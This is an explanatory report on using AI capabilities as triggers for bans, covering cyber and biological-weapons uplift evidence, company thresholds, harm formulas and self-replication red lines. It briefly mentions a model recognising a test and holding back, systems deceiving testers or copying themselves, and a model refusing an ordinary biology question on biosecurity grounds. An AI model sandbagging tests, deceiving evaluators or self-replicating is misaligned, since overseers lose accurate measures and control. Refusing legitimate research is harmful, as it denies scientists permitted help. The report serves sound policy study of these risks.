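# Capabilities as proxies for harm in capability-triggered AI prohibitions

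## Capability triggers and the ways they can misjudge harm

A capability trigger is a rule that bans or restricts an AI system once somebody shows, or the law presumes, that the system can do a stated thing, such as copy itself to another computer, deceive the people who test it, help a novice make a weapon or find flaws in software. Nobody has to suffer harm before the rule takes effect. Rule-makers use the capability as an observable proxy for the harm they want to prevent, which is usually catastrophic. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) takes its threshold for catastrophic harm from two recent state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which set it at harm that kills or badly hurts over 50 people or destroys over $1 billion in value. Some capabilities track harm on that scale more closely than others, and banning the wrong system has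 a downside.

### Five places to put a trigger

A rule can take effect at any of five points, listed here roughly in order of time. The first is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's SB 53, for example, sets its threshold for frontier models at 10^26 operations. The second is capability, which a developer can test for as soon as the model exists. A behaviour trigger depends on what the system does or tends to do in given circumstances, such as attacking outside computers during a test. A use trigger depends on what a person does with the system, such as making sexual images of children. An outcome trigger applies only once the damage has happened.

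Triggers further along this row are closer to the harm but leave less time to prevent it. A regulator can count operations before training has finished, but before anyone knows much about what the model will be able to do. After a disaster, the regulator knows what happened but can no longer prevent it. Capability is near the early end, so it appeals to people who worry about irreversible harms, but it requires a large guess about whether harm will follow.

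Most governments have chosen the later points. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) reviewed the AI rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, that have no leading AI developer of their own. Prohibitions there address how people use AI systems nearly four times as often as what the systems can do. The researchers consider this a weakness because enforcement has to wait for harm. Their sample excludes the United States and China, home to the leading developers, who did the most to bring capability triggers into use.

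### Where the practice came from

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, dates the first major discussion of capability triggers to late 2023. He calls such a capability a tripwire. The developer commits that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and that it will delay the model if they are not. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI developers promised to publish the thresholds at which they would consider a severe risk intolerable, and 27 countries and the European Union signed a parallel statement. Campaigners also wanted red lines, which are limits that hold without case-by-case weighing. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces that idea from the treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines to the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a recent international appeal.

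The Seoul promise was about thresholds of risk, but the companies mostly wrote thresholds of capability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of twelve published company policies. Karnofsky pointed out in 2024 that the early ones came without an explanation of how they had been chosen. He did not fault the companies, since thorough research would have taken years while the models kept improving. He still set a demanding standard for a tripwire. Without safeguards, the capability should carry a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. The safeguards should also prevent more damage than they cost, including the cost of delaying useful applications.

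Later reviewers found that the companies had not closed the gap. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve company policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and no company reached 25 percent on stating how much risk it would tolerate. The scores measure only the written policies, and a company may act better or worse than its policy. A young industry was also likely to score badly against standards adapted from nuclear power. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describe the thresholds as using capabilities "as a proxy for risk", whereas aviation regulators directly cap the probability of a catastrophic failure. They argue that the companies' approach captures the possibility of harm but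 often leaves out context, especially who might attack and how.

Company thresholds for cyberattacks show how much it matters whether, and how, a capability trigger specifies the attacker. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording of several companies' thresholds. Amazon assumes a moderately skilled attacker, and Microsoft's lower tier assumes people of low to medium skill. Magic, a smaller developer, specifies, among other things, a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and a million dollars of computing. OpenAI names no attacker. Meta starts from outcomes, such as the automated takeover of a fully patched corporate network, and works back to the abilities that would make them possible. One model could therefore cross some of these thresholds and not others, even if everyone agreed about what it can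 do.

### From capability to harm

Several steps lie between a capability and a catastrophe. A system that can break into a defended company network without human help causes a catastrophe only if someone with a motive gets access to it, that person or the system on its own initiative attempts an intrusion, the target's defences fail, and the damage is large. Anterola and colleagues estimate that a successful intrusion into a large company costs about $4 million, far less than $1 billion. Jackson and colleagues make this distinction in their paper on risk modelling, where they describe capabilities as "risk sources, not risks in themselves".

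Anterola and colleagues express the chain as a formula. For each kind of attack,

E[H] = N × P × h

The expected harm in a year is E[H] = N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts that year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. An attack with several stages succeeds only if every stage does, so P is a product of probabilities. If one stage almost always fails, P stays small even when a system makes another stage certain to succeed.

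Criminals also did damage before AI, and a rule about AI should not count that damage against it. The next step therefore subtracts a baseline:

ΔE[H] = (N_AI × P_AI × h_AI) − (N_0 × P_0 × h_0)

The subscript AI marks the values in a world where attackers have the system, and the subscript 0 marks the values in a world where they do not. Adding up the differences for every kind of attack gives the marginal risk, the harm that the system adds. The last step allows for the release condition, meaning who can reach the system and how:

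ΔE[H]_r = s_r × ΔE[H]

Here r is the release condition and s_r is its multiplier. The multiplier is 1 when anyone can use the model through the developer's servers, and it falls below 1 when the developer restricts access. It can exceed 1 when the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), because anyone can then copy the model and remove its safeguards.

Capability enters these formulas indirectly, by bringing in more attackers (N), making their attempts succeed more often (P) or making each success more harmful (h). A laboratory test of a model provides evidence mainly about P, and only about its value under the test conditions.

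Anterola and colleagues illustrate the gap with hypothetical numbers. They suppose that without AI there are 80 million attempts a year to steal passwords through fake messages, that one in ten succeeds and that each success costs $10,000, for a total of $80 billion a year. They then suppose that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, adds 20 percent more attempts and that 12 percent of these succeed, causing $19.2 billion in extra harm. At the other extreme, they suppose 12 attempts a year to compromise systems on a national scale, with each success costing $10 billion. The model adds 2 percent more attempts, of which one in a thousand succeeds, causing about $2.4 million in extra harm.

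The extra harm under public access totals $67.9 billion a year across ten kinds of attack. About $49.7 billion of that comes from high-volume crime that takes little skill. Intrusion into large companies' networks, the ability that the best available tests measure, accounts for $18 billion.

None of these figures is a forecast. The researchers chose the values themselves and fitted them to an outside estimate of $500 billion a year in global cybercrime, whose 90 percent confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They call the dominance of low-skill crime a modelling choice. They also leave out whatever AI does for defenders, so the totals are gross. What the exercise does establish is how far the answer can move while the model stays the same, as it does in every row here:

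| Release condition | Multiplier | Modelled extra harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2.00 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access through the developer's servers | 1.00 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | about 0 | under $0.01 billion |

A capability test would give the same result for all five rows, yet the modelled harm from open weights is more than 400 times the harm from vetted access. The multipliers are the least well supported part of the calculation. Anterola and colleagues cite no source for them and describe them as targets for auditors to check. The range for vetted users reflects a guess that petty criminals rarely pass an identity check and that government hackers usually can. Safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of its level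 under public access to bring the extra harm below $1 billion a year, and the researchers do not claim that any existing safeguard achieves this.

### An invented example

Suppose that developers build 1,000 AI systems and that 5 of them would lead to a catastrophe. A regulator bans every system flagged by a capability test, which flags 4 of the 5 and 100 of the other 995. Of the 104 banned systems, 4 (3.8 percent) are dangerous, and one dangerous system remains in use. The same arithmetic applies to any ban triggered by a capability test.

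The trigger here is over-inclusive because it catches 100 systems that would do no serious harm, and it is also under-inclusive because it misses one that would. Making the trigger harder to meet would probably spare some of the 100, at the risk of missing one of the 4 harmful systems it now catches.

Only 3.8 percent of the banned systems are dangerous because dangerous systems are rare. The test catches four in five of them and wrongly flags about one harmless system in ten, and a flagged system is about 34 times as likely to be dangerous as an unflagged one. If 50 of the 1,000 systems were dangerous and the test made errors at the same rates, about 30 percent of the banned systems would be dangerous. Nobody knows how common dangerous systems are among real AI systems, so nobody can work out from a test's accuracy alone how over-inclusive a ban would be.

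Whether avoiding 4 catastrophes is worth losing 100 useful systems depends on how much harm each catastrophe would do and how much benefit each system would bring. It also depends on what happens to a flagged system. Karnofsky's tripwires call for safeguards first and delay only if the safeguards are not ready, so a false alarm does less harm than it would under a ban. A system's danger depends on who can use it, though the example treats it as fixed. A model might belong among the 5 dangerous systems if its developer published the weights, and among the other 995 if only the developer's staff could use it.

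Anthropic encountered over-inclusion in its own policy in April 2026. One of its thresholds covers models that significantly help expert teams make chemical or biological weapons with the potential for damage far beyond that of COVID-19. In the safety report on its model Claude Opus 4.7, the company conceded that "many models already" meet this threshold as literally worded. It judged that a literal reading did not match the risks behind the policy, did not treat the threshold as crossed and signalled that it would probably rewrite the text. Anterola and colleagues take this to mean that Anthropic regards its own wording as a poor proxy. The company may well be right, but it could set the wording aside because it had written the rule. A court applying a statute would have less freedom to do so. Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a trigger misfired or the company preferred not to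 act on it.

### Where the errors come from

A trigger can go wrong because the test mismeasures the capability, because the capability does not lead to the harm, or because the harm comes by another route. Better tests can fix only the first problem. To extend the invented example, suppose that 20 of the 100 harmless systems that the test flagged lack the capability and owe their scores to a flaw in the test. The other 80 have the capability, but nobody dangerous can get access to them, nobody tries to misuse them, or the defences hold. The one dangerous system that the test missed lacks the capability and does its damage in some other way. A perfect test would no longer flag the 20, which would raise the share of dangerous systems among those banned from 3.8 percent to 4.8 percent, but the regulator would still miss the one.

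Capability tests can err in both directions. Ziosi and colleagues note that evaluators often give a model less computing time, fewer attempts and poorer tools than its eventual users will have, which understates what it can do. Small changes in the wording of a task can also change the result substantially. Anterola and colleagues rely on a cyber test that has both problems, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Performance has kept improving as evaluators let the model process more text, with no plateau so far, so a model that fails at one limit may pass at a higher one. The samples are also small. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 runs, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 3 to 56 percent.

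Even a clear test result may not hold in the real world. Mythos Preview completed the simulated attack in 6 runs out of 10, which suggests a P of 0.60. Anterola and colleagues also estimated P by multiplying experts' estimates for each stage of a ransomware attack, and got 0.084, about a seventh as much. They do not resolve the discrepancy, and part of it may come from using estimates for a different kind of attack. Karnofsky's answer to such doubts is the limit eval, the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. For weapons, the model might have to coach an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making one. He accepts that a model could pass such a test and still lack the dangerous ability in the real world, but he advises assuming that it has the ability, which means deliberate over-inclusion.

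The second kind of error arises further along the chain, among attackers and defenders. Defenders may react before a capability does much harm. In Karnofsky's example of a model that is good at fraud, the first incidents might push banks to spend more on detection, some of it using the same AI, before losses grew very large. Whether a model crosses a threshold can also depend on the baseline. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold compares attackers who have generative AI with attackers who do not, while OpenAI's cyber thresholds specify no comparison, so a model can cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that if each developer compares its new model with its rivals' latest, each release adds little while the total risk climbs unnoticed.

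Whether a capability leads to harm also depends on propensity, how likely a system is to do something it can do. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the holder of powerful AI could reassure its adversaries, finds problems with guarantees about both capabilities and propensities. Dangerous abilities may emerge as a by-product of general ability, so a developer who promised their absence would have to actively remove them, and limits broad enough to succeed could stop AI from helping with useful science. A promise about propensity depends on making systems refuse certain requests reliably, and no one yet knows how to do that. The difficulty of limiting capabilities counts against capability triggers, but the unreliability of refusals is among the better reasons for having them, since a regulator who cannot trust a system to refuse a request may prefer that it be unable to carry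 it out.

When a policy relies on a list of capabilities, the hardest error to notice is a harm that the list doesn't cover. Most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues reviewed scored near zero on looking for risks they had not already named. A capability missing from the list triggers no rule, just as if it had never been tested. In April 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High, the lower of its two danger levels for cyberattack, and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the same simulated network, but no rule in Anthropic's scaling policy took effect, because the policy has no cyber threshold.

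Making a capability trigger more precise does not help much. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a set of interviews, one researcher said of red lines against AI that rapidly improves itself that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the abstract danger behind it. A vague line covers more routes to the danger, but its critics can keep arguing over whether a model has crossed it. Another interviewee, who had worked at a leading laboratory, described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", which is a fair account of why people still want them.

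How much harm a capability trigger misses also depends on whether one counts total annual damage or only single disasters. Anterola and colleagues calculate that a model that never completes the simulated network attack, and so never sets off their proposed trigger, still adds $49.9 billion a year in damage under public access. Nearly all of it comes from many small losses to petty fraud and commodity malware. Like their other figures, this one rests on unsourced assumptions. SB 53 counts damage from a single incident, and none of these crimes would come near its billion-dollar threshold, so a legislator concerned only with single disasters would say that the trigger had missed nothing.

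## Biological weapons knowledge: test scores against a laboratory trial

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all list help with biological weapons as a dangerous capability, but there is very little history for checking forecasts of that harm. Criminals attack computer networks every day, so a mistaken prediction about cyberattacks eventually shows up in the damage figures. Deliberate biological attacks are very rare, and Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reported that nobody had carried one out with AI's help as of February 2026. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reported in October 2026 that there was no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project on its own.

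Companies and regulators therefore rely on tests. The cheapest are sets of questions about laboratory problems. Written planning exercises are closer to what an attacker would have to do, and physical laboratory work is closer still. Models score very well on the questions, but the one large randomised trial of laboratory work found that AI gave novices little measurable help.

### Questions and written plans

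The Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the nonprofit SecureBio, is a widely used set of 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Three dozen leading experts averaged 22 percent on portions of the test, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Novices with AI help scored 28 percent, and the latest models scored 55 to 61 percent on their own, about as well as teams of the best virologists. A ban triggered by better-than-expert scores would have applied from early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of the virologists on questions in their own specialties.

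Experts who score 22 percent on the test still run virology laboratories, so it measures only part of what laboratory work requires. The novices also got much weaker results with the models than the models could get alone, although some of that gap may come from comparing older models with newer ones.

Scale Labs, the research arm of Scale AI, worked with SecureBio and two universities to test novices on a wider range of computer-based work, using eight sets of biology tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet, and on several task sets they also beat trained experts. None of the tasks required handling a living sample. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares the accuracy gain with the much weaker laboratory result.

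Question tests also become less informative as models improve. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), found that many tasks in existing tests no longer provide information about new models. Recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks, which researchers think matter most for real-world risk. Once every leading model passes a test, a trigger based on it applies to all of them, and a regulator cannot use it to determine which is more dangerous.

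In written planning exercises, people produce a plan or protocol that experts grade. Anterola and colleagues describe a 2024 RAND exercise in which some teams planned attacks with the help of AI and others had only the internet. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. In Anthropic's own trials of later models, people with access to Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on their protocols as people without it, and the ratio rose to 1.97 with Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic had decided in advance that a ratio of 2 would signal concern.

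The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, was slightly less helpful than its predecessor and made more critical errors. Anterola and colleagues caution that the samples were small and that Anthropic published no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the dip could be noise. A model might also recognise the trial as a test and hold back. A legal trigger at exactly 2 would depend on differences that trials of this size can't measure reliably.

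Experts who test the models informally are often more alarmed. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) summarises tests that scientists described to the New York Times. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, said that one chatbot "was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such answers reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm. The companies have an interest in saying so, but the tests are also limited, because Relman knew the subject well enough to recognise a good answer and a novice might not be able to tell it from a bad one.

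### The trial of 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied the question in a laboratory. Their nonprofit, Active Site, recruited 153 people around Boston with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone.

For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a laboratory for four hours a day. They attempted five tasks that together represented the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They knew the goal of each task but received no instructions, and the staff did not help them. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with GPT-5 added partway through. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off. The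 staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

The researchers had registered their main measure in advance: how many people would finish all three of the core tasks.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

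AI made no detectable difference to the main measure. It came closest in growing cells, one of the core tasks, where a gap as large as the one observed would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time if AI had no effect. Among the people who attended regularly, the figure was 2.5 percent. The AI users also finished that task about six days sooner.

So few people finished the core tasks that the researchers also pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it carries less weight than the registered one. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability that AI helps at all is about 86 percent. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

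### What the trial can rule out

The trial was too small for success rates as low as the ones it found. Its designers had assumed that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group would finish the core tasks. Specialists and experienced forecasters surveyed in advance predicted 12 percent for the internet group and 27 percent for the AI group. Both sets of estimates were far too high, especially for the AI group. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the team's summary, explains that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants can swing the result. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, at 7.8 percent against 6.6 percent.

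Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial with so few successes had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. The result is therefore compatible with AI giving novices no help and with AI doubling their odds. Much larger effects, such as a tenfold gain, are very unlikely for these models under these conditions, because the direct comparison on the core tasks and the pooled estimate both have an upper limit of about 2.6.

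Small gains can compound over a long project. If AI made success 1.4 times as likely at each of three independent stages, it would make success at all three about 2.7 times as likely. The researchers' estimate for the three core tasks together is lower, at 1.32, because AI did not help equally with all of them.

The trial also differed from a real attempt in several ways. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the researchers simplified some tasks, which would make the trial easier than reality. But participants were not allowed to study at home or ask anyone for help, restrictions that a determined attacker would not face. Attackers might also have more time, more practice with AI and better software built around it. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026), says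 nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects, but that this one led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat.

No randomised trial of physical laboratory work with 2026 models appears to have been published since. The earlier trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and developers released four new frontier models during it. The METR author proposes running trials about every six months to check the cheaper tests that companies use before each release. He says this works only if a company can still tighten safeguards after release, which rules out models whose weights anyone can download. Finding enough participants need not be an obstacle, since *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which describes a comparison of a pre-release model with internet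 access, reports recruiting 527 teams of non-experts in four weapons domains.

### Bad advice and unskilled hands

How long the result stays relevant depends on why the novices failed. One explanation is that they lacked tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire by doing laboratory work and watching others do it. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and the AI group came to see AI as less useful over the eight weeks. If hands-on skill is the main barrier, a better chatbot would do little to help novices.

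A November 2026 reanalysis, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), complicates this explanation. It used the participants' chat logs and notebooks to re-examine one of the core tasks, which began with choosing materials from a list and deciding how to combine them. This step takes no manual skill. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 AI users who reached it as choosing correctly, but many of them had requested several items, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 people succeeded.

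By this count, the success rate for the hands-on work could be as high as 41 percent, compared with 21 percent by the original count. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the people with bad plans might have failed at the hands-on work anyway. Both explanations have some support, since 31 of the 60 were using a plan that could not work, often after consulting models that gave wrong advice, and 17 of the 29 with a workable plan still failed. In the reanalysis, 2026 models no longer made several of the consequential mistakes and coped better with badly written questions, so a new trial could well find a larger effect.

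Newer models still struggle with some of the judgement that laboratory work requires. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records behind 20 real laboratory decisions and asked them to choose what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge but had failed to apply it. A novice, unlike an expert, probably could not supply such hints. The scores are low partly because the researchers reworked any task that an AI solved too easily.

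Professional scientists also seem to gain less from AI in laboratory work than in desk work, according to a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Robots may eventually make laboratory work less of a barrier. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, describes how GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 protein-making experiments and an automated laboratory ran them, cutting the protein's cost by 40 percent from the previous best. People chose the goal, set the constraints and improved some of the ingredients, and the company that ran the laboratory has far more equipment than a lone attacker would. Anterola and colleagues conclude from such developments that the physical barriers still hold but are eroding, and that safety arguments based on them need regular checking.

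### What the developers decided

The companies did not wait for the trial. In May 2025 Anthropic provisionally treated the lower of its two chemical and biological thresholds as crossed by Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI took a similar step with GPT-5 later that year. Anterola and colleagues compare the wording and status of the thresholds:

| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
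| Anthropic | Significant help to people with basic technical training. Treated as crossed since May 2025, including for Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview in April 2026 | Significant help to expert teams in causing damage far beyond COVID-19. Judged not crossed by either model |
| OpenAI | Meaningful help to novices in making known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Treated as crossed by GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 | Help for experts in creating a highly dangerous new threat, or a model that does the whole job itself. OpenAI presents its GPT-5.5 tests as ruling this out |
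| Google DeepMind | Help to attackers with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale. Judged not crossed by Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 | None published |

OpenAI and Anthropic treated their lower thresholds as crossed more out of uncertainty than because of a finding. OpenAI said it did "not have definitive evidence" that GPT-5 could give novices this kind of help. Anthropic wrote of its lower threshold that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes" it. Both companies added safeguards because they could not rule out the danger.

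A company that wrongly treats a threshold as crossed pays for extra filters and inconveniences some biologists. A prohibition with the same standard of proof would have taken Anthropic's and OpenAI's leading models off the market in 2025, even though a trial that year, which included some of those models, did not show that they helped novices finish the core tasks. Someone worried about a pandemic could argue that doubling even a tiny chance of one matters when millions of lives are at stake, and the trial does not rule out a doubling. The strength of that argument depends on how small the chance is, which the trial did not measure.

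Anthropic's decision on the higher threshold also rests on judgement. In its tests of Mythos Preview, no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. The model scored above the 75th percentile of human participants on a biological design test. Anthropic considers this result an early sign of the more dangerous ability, necessary but not sufficient. For Opus 4.7, the company set aside the threshold's literal wording.

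OpenAI's fixed comparison with 2021 avoids the shifting baseline that Ziosi and colleagues warn about. But as AI improves, nearly every capable new model will cross the threshold, including those that add nothing to what is already available.

### Why there is no numerical floor

Anterola and colleagues tried to turn the companies' wording into a common numerical minimum. They proposed one for cyberattacks, based on completing the simulated network intrusion, but concluded that the evidence was too limited to set one for biology.

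Their expected-harm formula needs the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm from each success. In cybersecurity, records of past attacks give at least rough values. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the researchers put the number of attempts at effectively zero, and nobody has observed the other two values. Experts can estimate them, but there are no past attacks to check the estimates against.

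It is also hard to infer an attack's chance of success from test scores, because an attack has several stages and most of the available tests cover only the early ones. AI helps most where the barrier is information, and models already score close to the maximum on tests of such knowledge. The later stages depend more on materials, equipment and skill. Improving a stage that already succeeds half the time can at most double the overall chance of success, while improving one that succeeds one time in ten could raise it tenfold. A near-perfect score on the information stages is therefore weak evidence of danger until the physical stages also become easier.

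This reasoning can also understate the risk. Anterola and colleagues point out that calculations that assume a single route do this when an attacker could try another. If a stage can succeed by any of three independent routes, each with a one-in-ten chance, its overall chance is about 27 percent.

A floor would apply when expert estimates showed, with a wide margin for uncertainty, that a model multiplied the chance of success by more than a fixed amount, such as Anthropic's factor of 2, and that most of the gain came in the physical stages. Nobody has produced those estimates. No existing test covers every stage, still separates strong models from weak ones, and is accepted across companies.

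The floor would also be far above the legal definition of catastrophe. SB 53's definition includes an incident that kills more than 50 people, while the companies' higher thresholds concern damage beyond that of a pandemic. A model could therefore help cause a catastrophe under the statute while remaining well below those thresholds.

### Two opposite complaints

In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, written for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Lewis (2026) argues that calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons are "disconnected from reality". He says the major powers do not share a sense of the threat, China and Russia seem unwilling to negotiate seriously, and each additional party makes agreement harder. He also doubts the link between capability and harm. He thinks that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, because they are unpredictable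 and may infect the attacker, and that AI can help design more sophisticated weapons without making them more attractive to use.

If Lewis is right, a trigger based on making weapons is set at the wrong stage. But his claim that the weapons are easy to make fits governments better than amateurs, since only about 6 percent of the novices in the trial completed a simplified version of part of the work. Fear of infecting themselves also deters states more than it would deter someone who does not expect to survive.

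The opposing worry, argued by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is that AI could give malicious but otherwise average people an ability that only experts have had. Transformer contrasts this with the view of David Manheim, who runs a nonprofit concerned with long-term human survival, that very few people want to commit terrorism and that those who do rarely have the expertise. They can both be right, because the scarcity of motivated experts has protected the public so far, and AI might reduce that protection by supplying the expertise. The lack of past attacks cannot show how many people would have carried one out if they had known how.

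*Smokey, This is not ’Nam*, a 2026 forum post, complains that models have already crossed the line for chemical weapons and that nothing happened. The post points out that company thresholds mention chemical weapons while the companies concentrate on biology. Anthropic, for example, says it focuses mainly on biological risks with the largest consequences, such as pandemics. But Anthropic's lower threshold covers both kinds of weapon, and the company did treat it as crossed, so the claim that nothing happened needs qualifying. The complaint is stronger if it is about what the company then chose to test and guard against.

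The people who replied to the post disagreed about whether the danger was real. One argued that no amount of advice replaces controlled materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, and noted that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had spent about $30 million on its production plant. The post's author thought the necessary equipment would cost far less. Neither cited a trial in which novices attempted the work. If the author is right, the companies' focus on pandemics leaves a gap, because a chemical attack could kill more than 50 people while doing far less damage than COVID-19.

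### The cost to ordinary biology

Safeguards also hinder biologists whose work has nothing to do with weapons. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher's blog post, reports that Claude Opus refused test prompts about the structure of DNA in the same week that it freely discussed the genetics of disease-causing viruses. In September 2026 the researcher and a colleague asked several models to explain a standard technique for preparing patient samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The colleague, an expert in the field, gave Claude Opus 5's answer 75 percent and gave 85 percent each to Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, two models with openly published weights.

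This was one question, and the person who wrote it also graded the answers. It still shows that capability-based restrictions could make a more capable model less useful to honest researchers while rivals outside the restrictions answer the same question. In the refusal notice, Anthropic attributed the model's stronger safeguards to its greater capability. The comparison does not show how readily the open models would help with a dangerous request.

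Some scientists told the New York Times, according to SFist, that tighter limits on AI's biological abilities could hold back drug discovery. Filters also block legitimate work in cybersecurity, but in biology the result can be a lost medicine. METR's author expects false alarms to do more harm as models become more useful to science. He advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, partly because practice with real users reduces mistaken refusals.

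### Models that do not chat

Most of these thresholds and tests are designed for general-purpose chatbots that give advice. Biological design tools are specialised models, trained on genetic sequences or protein structures, that propose new ones. They do not answer questions, so a test of laboratory questions cannot measure what they can do. Anterola and colleagues explain that chatbots mainly make information easier to obtain, while design tools affect the biological agent itself.

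In August 2026, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute published a study of viruses designed by AI. They used two models called Evo, which learn patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text, according to *Scientists use AI to design new viruses for the first time* (Ozkan, 2026). The viruses infect only bacteria and may one day help treat drug-resistant infections. The team made and tested 285 designs, and 16 worked, according to *AI is already changing biology and medicine, but guardrails are necessary* (Hindustan Times). Some reproduced faster than the natural virus the team had started from.

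It is debatable how much the models invented. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (2026), eukaryote, a blogger with academic experience of viruses that infect bacteria, objects that the researchers had given the model extra training on close relatives of the target virus. The blogger compares the result to a language model rewording a famous poem it has memorised. However, one successful design included a protein from a more distant relative, a change that earlier engineers had tried and failed to make. The blogger thinks the achievement is overstated but still wants this research to stop.

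A list written for chatbots could miss such models. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* notes that a relatively small model can produce results like these after training on the right biological data, so it would likely fall far below a threshold such as SB 53's 10^26 operations. A university and a nonprofit made Evo, so the policies that the large AI companies wrote for themselves don't apply to it. A wider trigger covering any model able to design a working virus would include Evo, but it would also cover the search for treatments for resistant infections. Brian Hie, who worked on the viruses, told the New York Times that newer versions can generate proteins that might help fight cancer and that they could also produce new toxins.

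## Self-replication: copying in a laboratory and spreading in the world

Self-replication is the ability of an AI system to set up working copies of itself on other computers. Some scientists and campaigners want to prohibit it, largely because a system that can copy itself might do harm without any human action, whereas instructions for making a weapon do no harm until a person acts on them.

### The red line and the harm behind it

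Twenty-four experts signed a list of five red lines in March 2024 at an International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) meeting in Beijing, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. They included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. The first red line in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out any AI system that is "able to copy or improve itself" unless people explicitly approve and help. It also covers systems that create new AI systems of similar or greater ability. Because the red line applies to the ability to copy, a system could cross it without ever copying itself.

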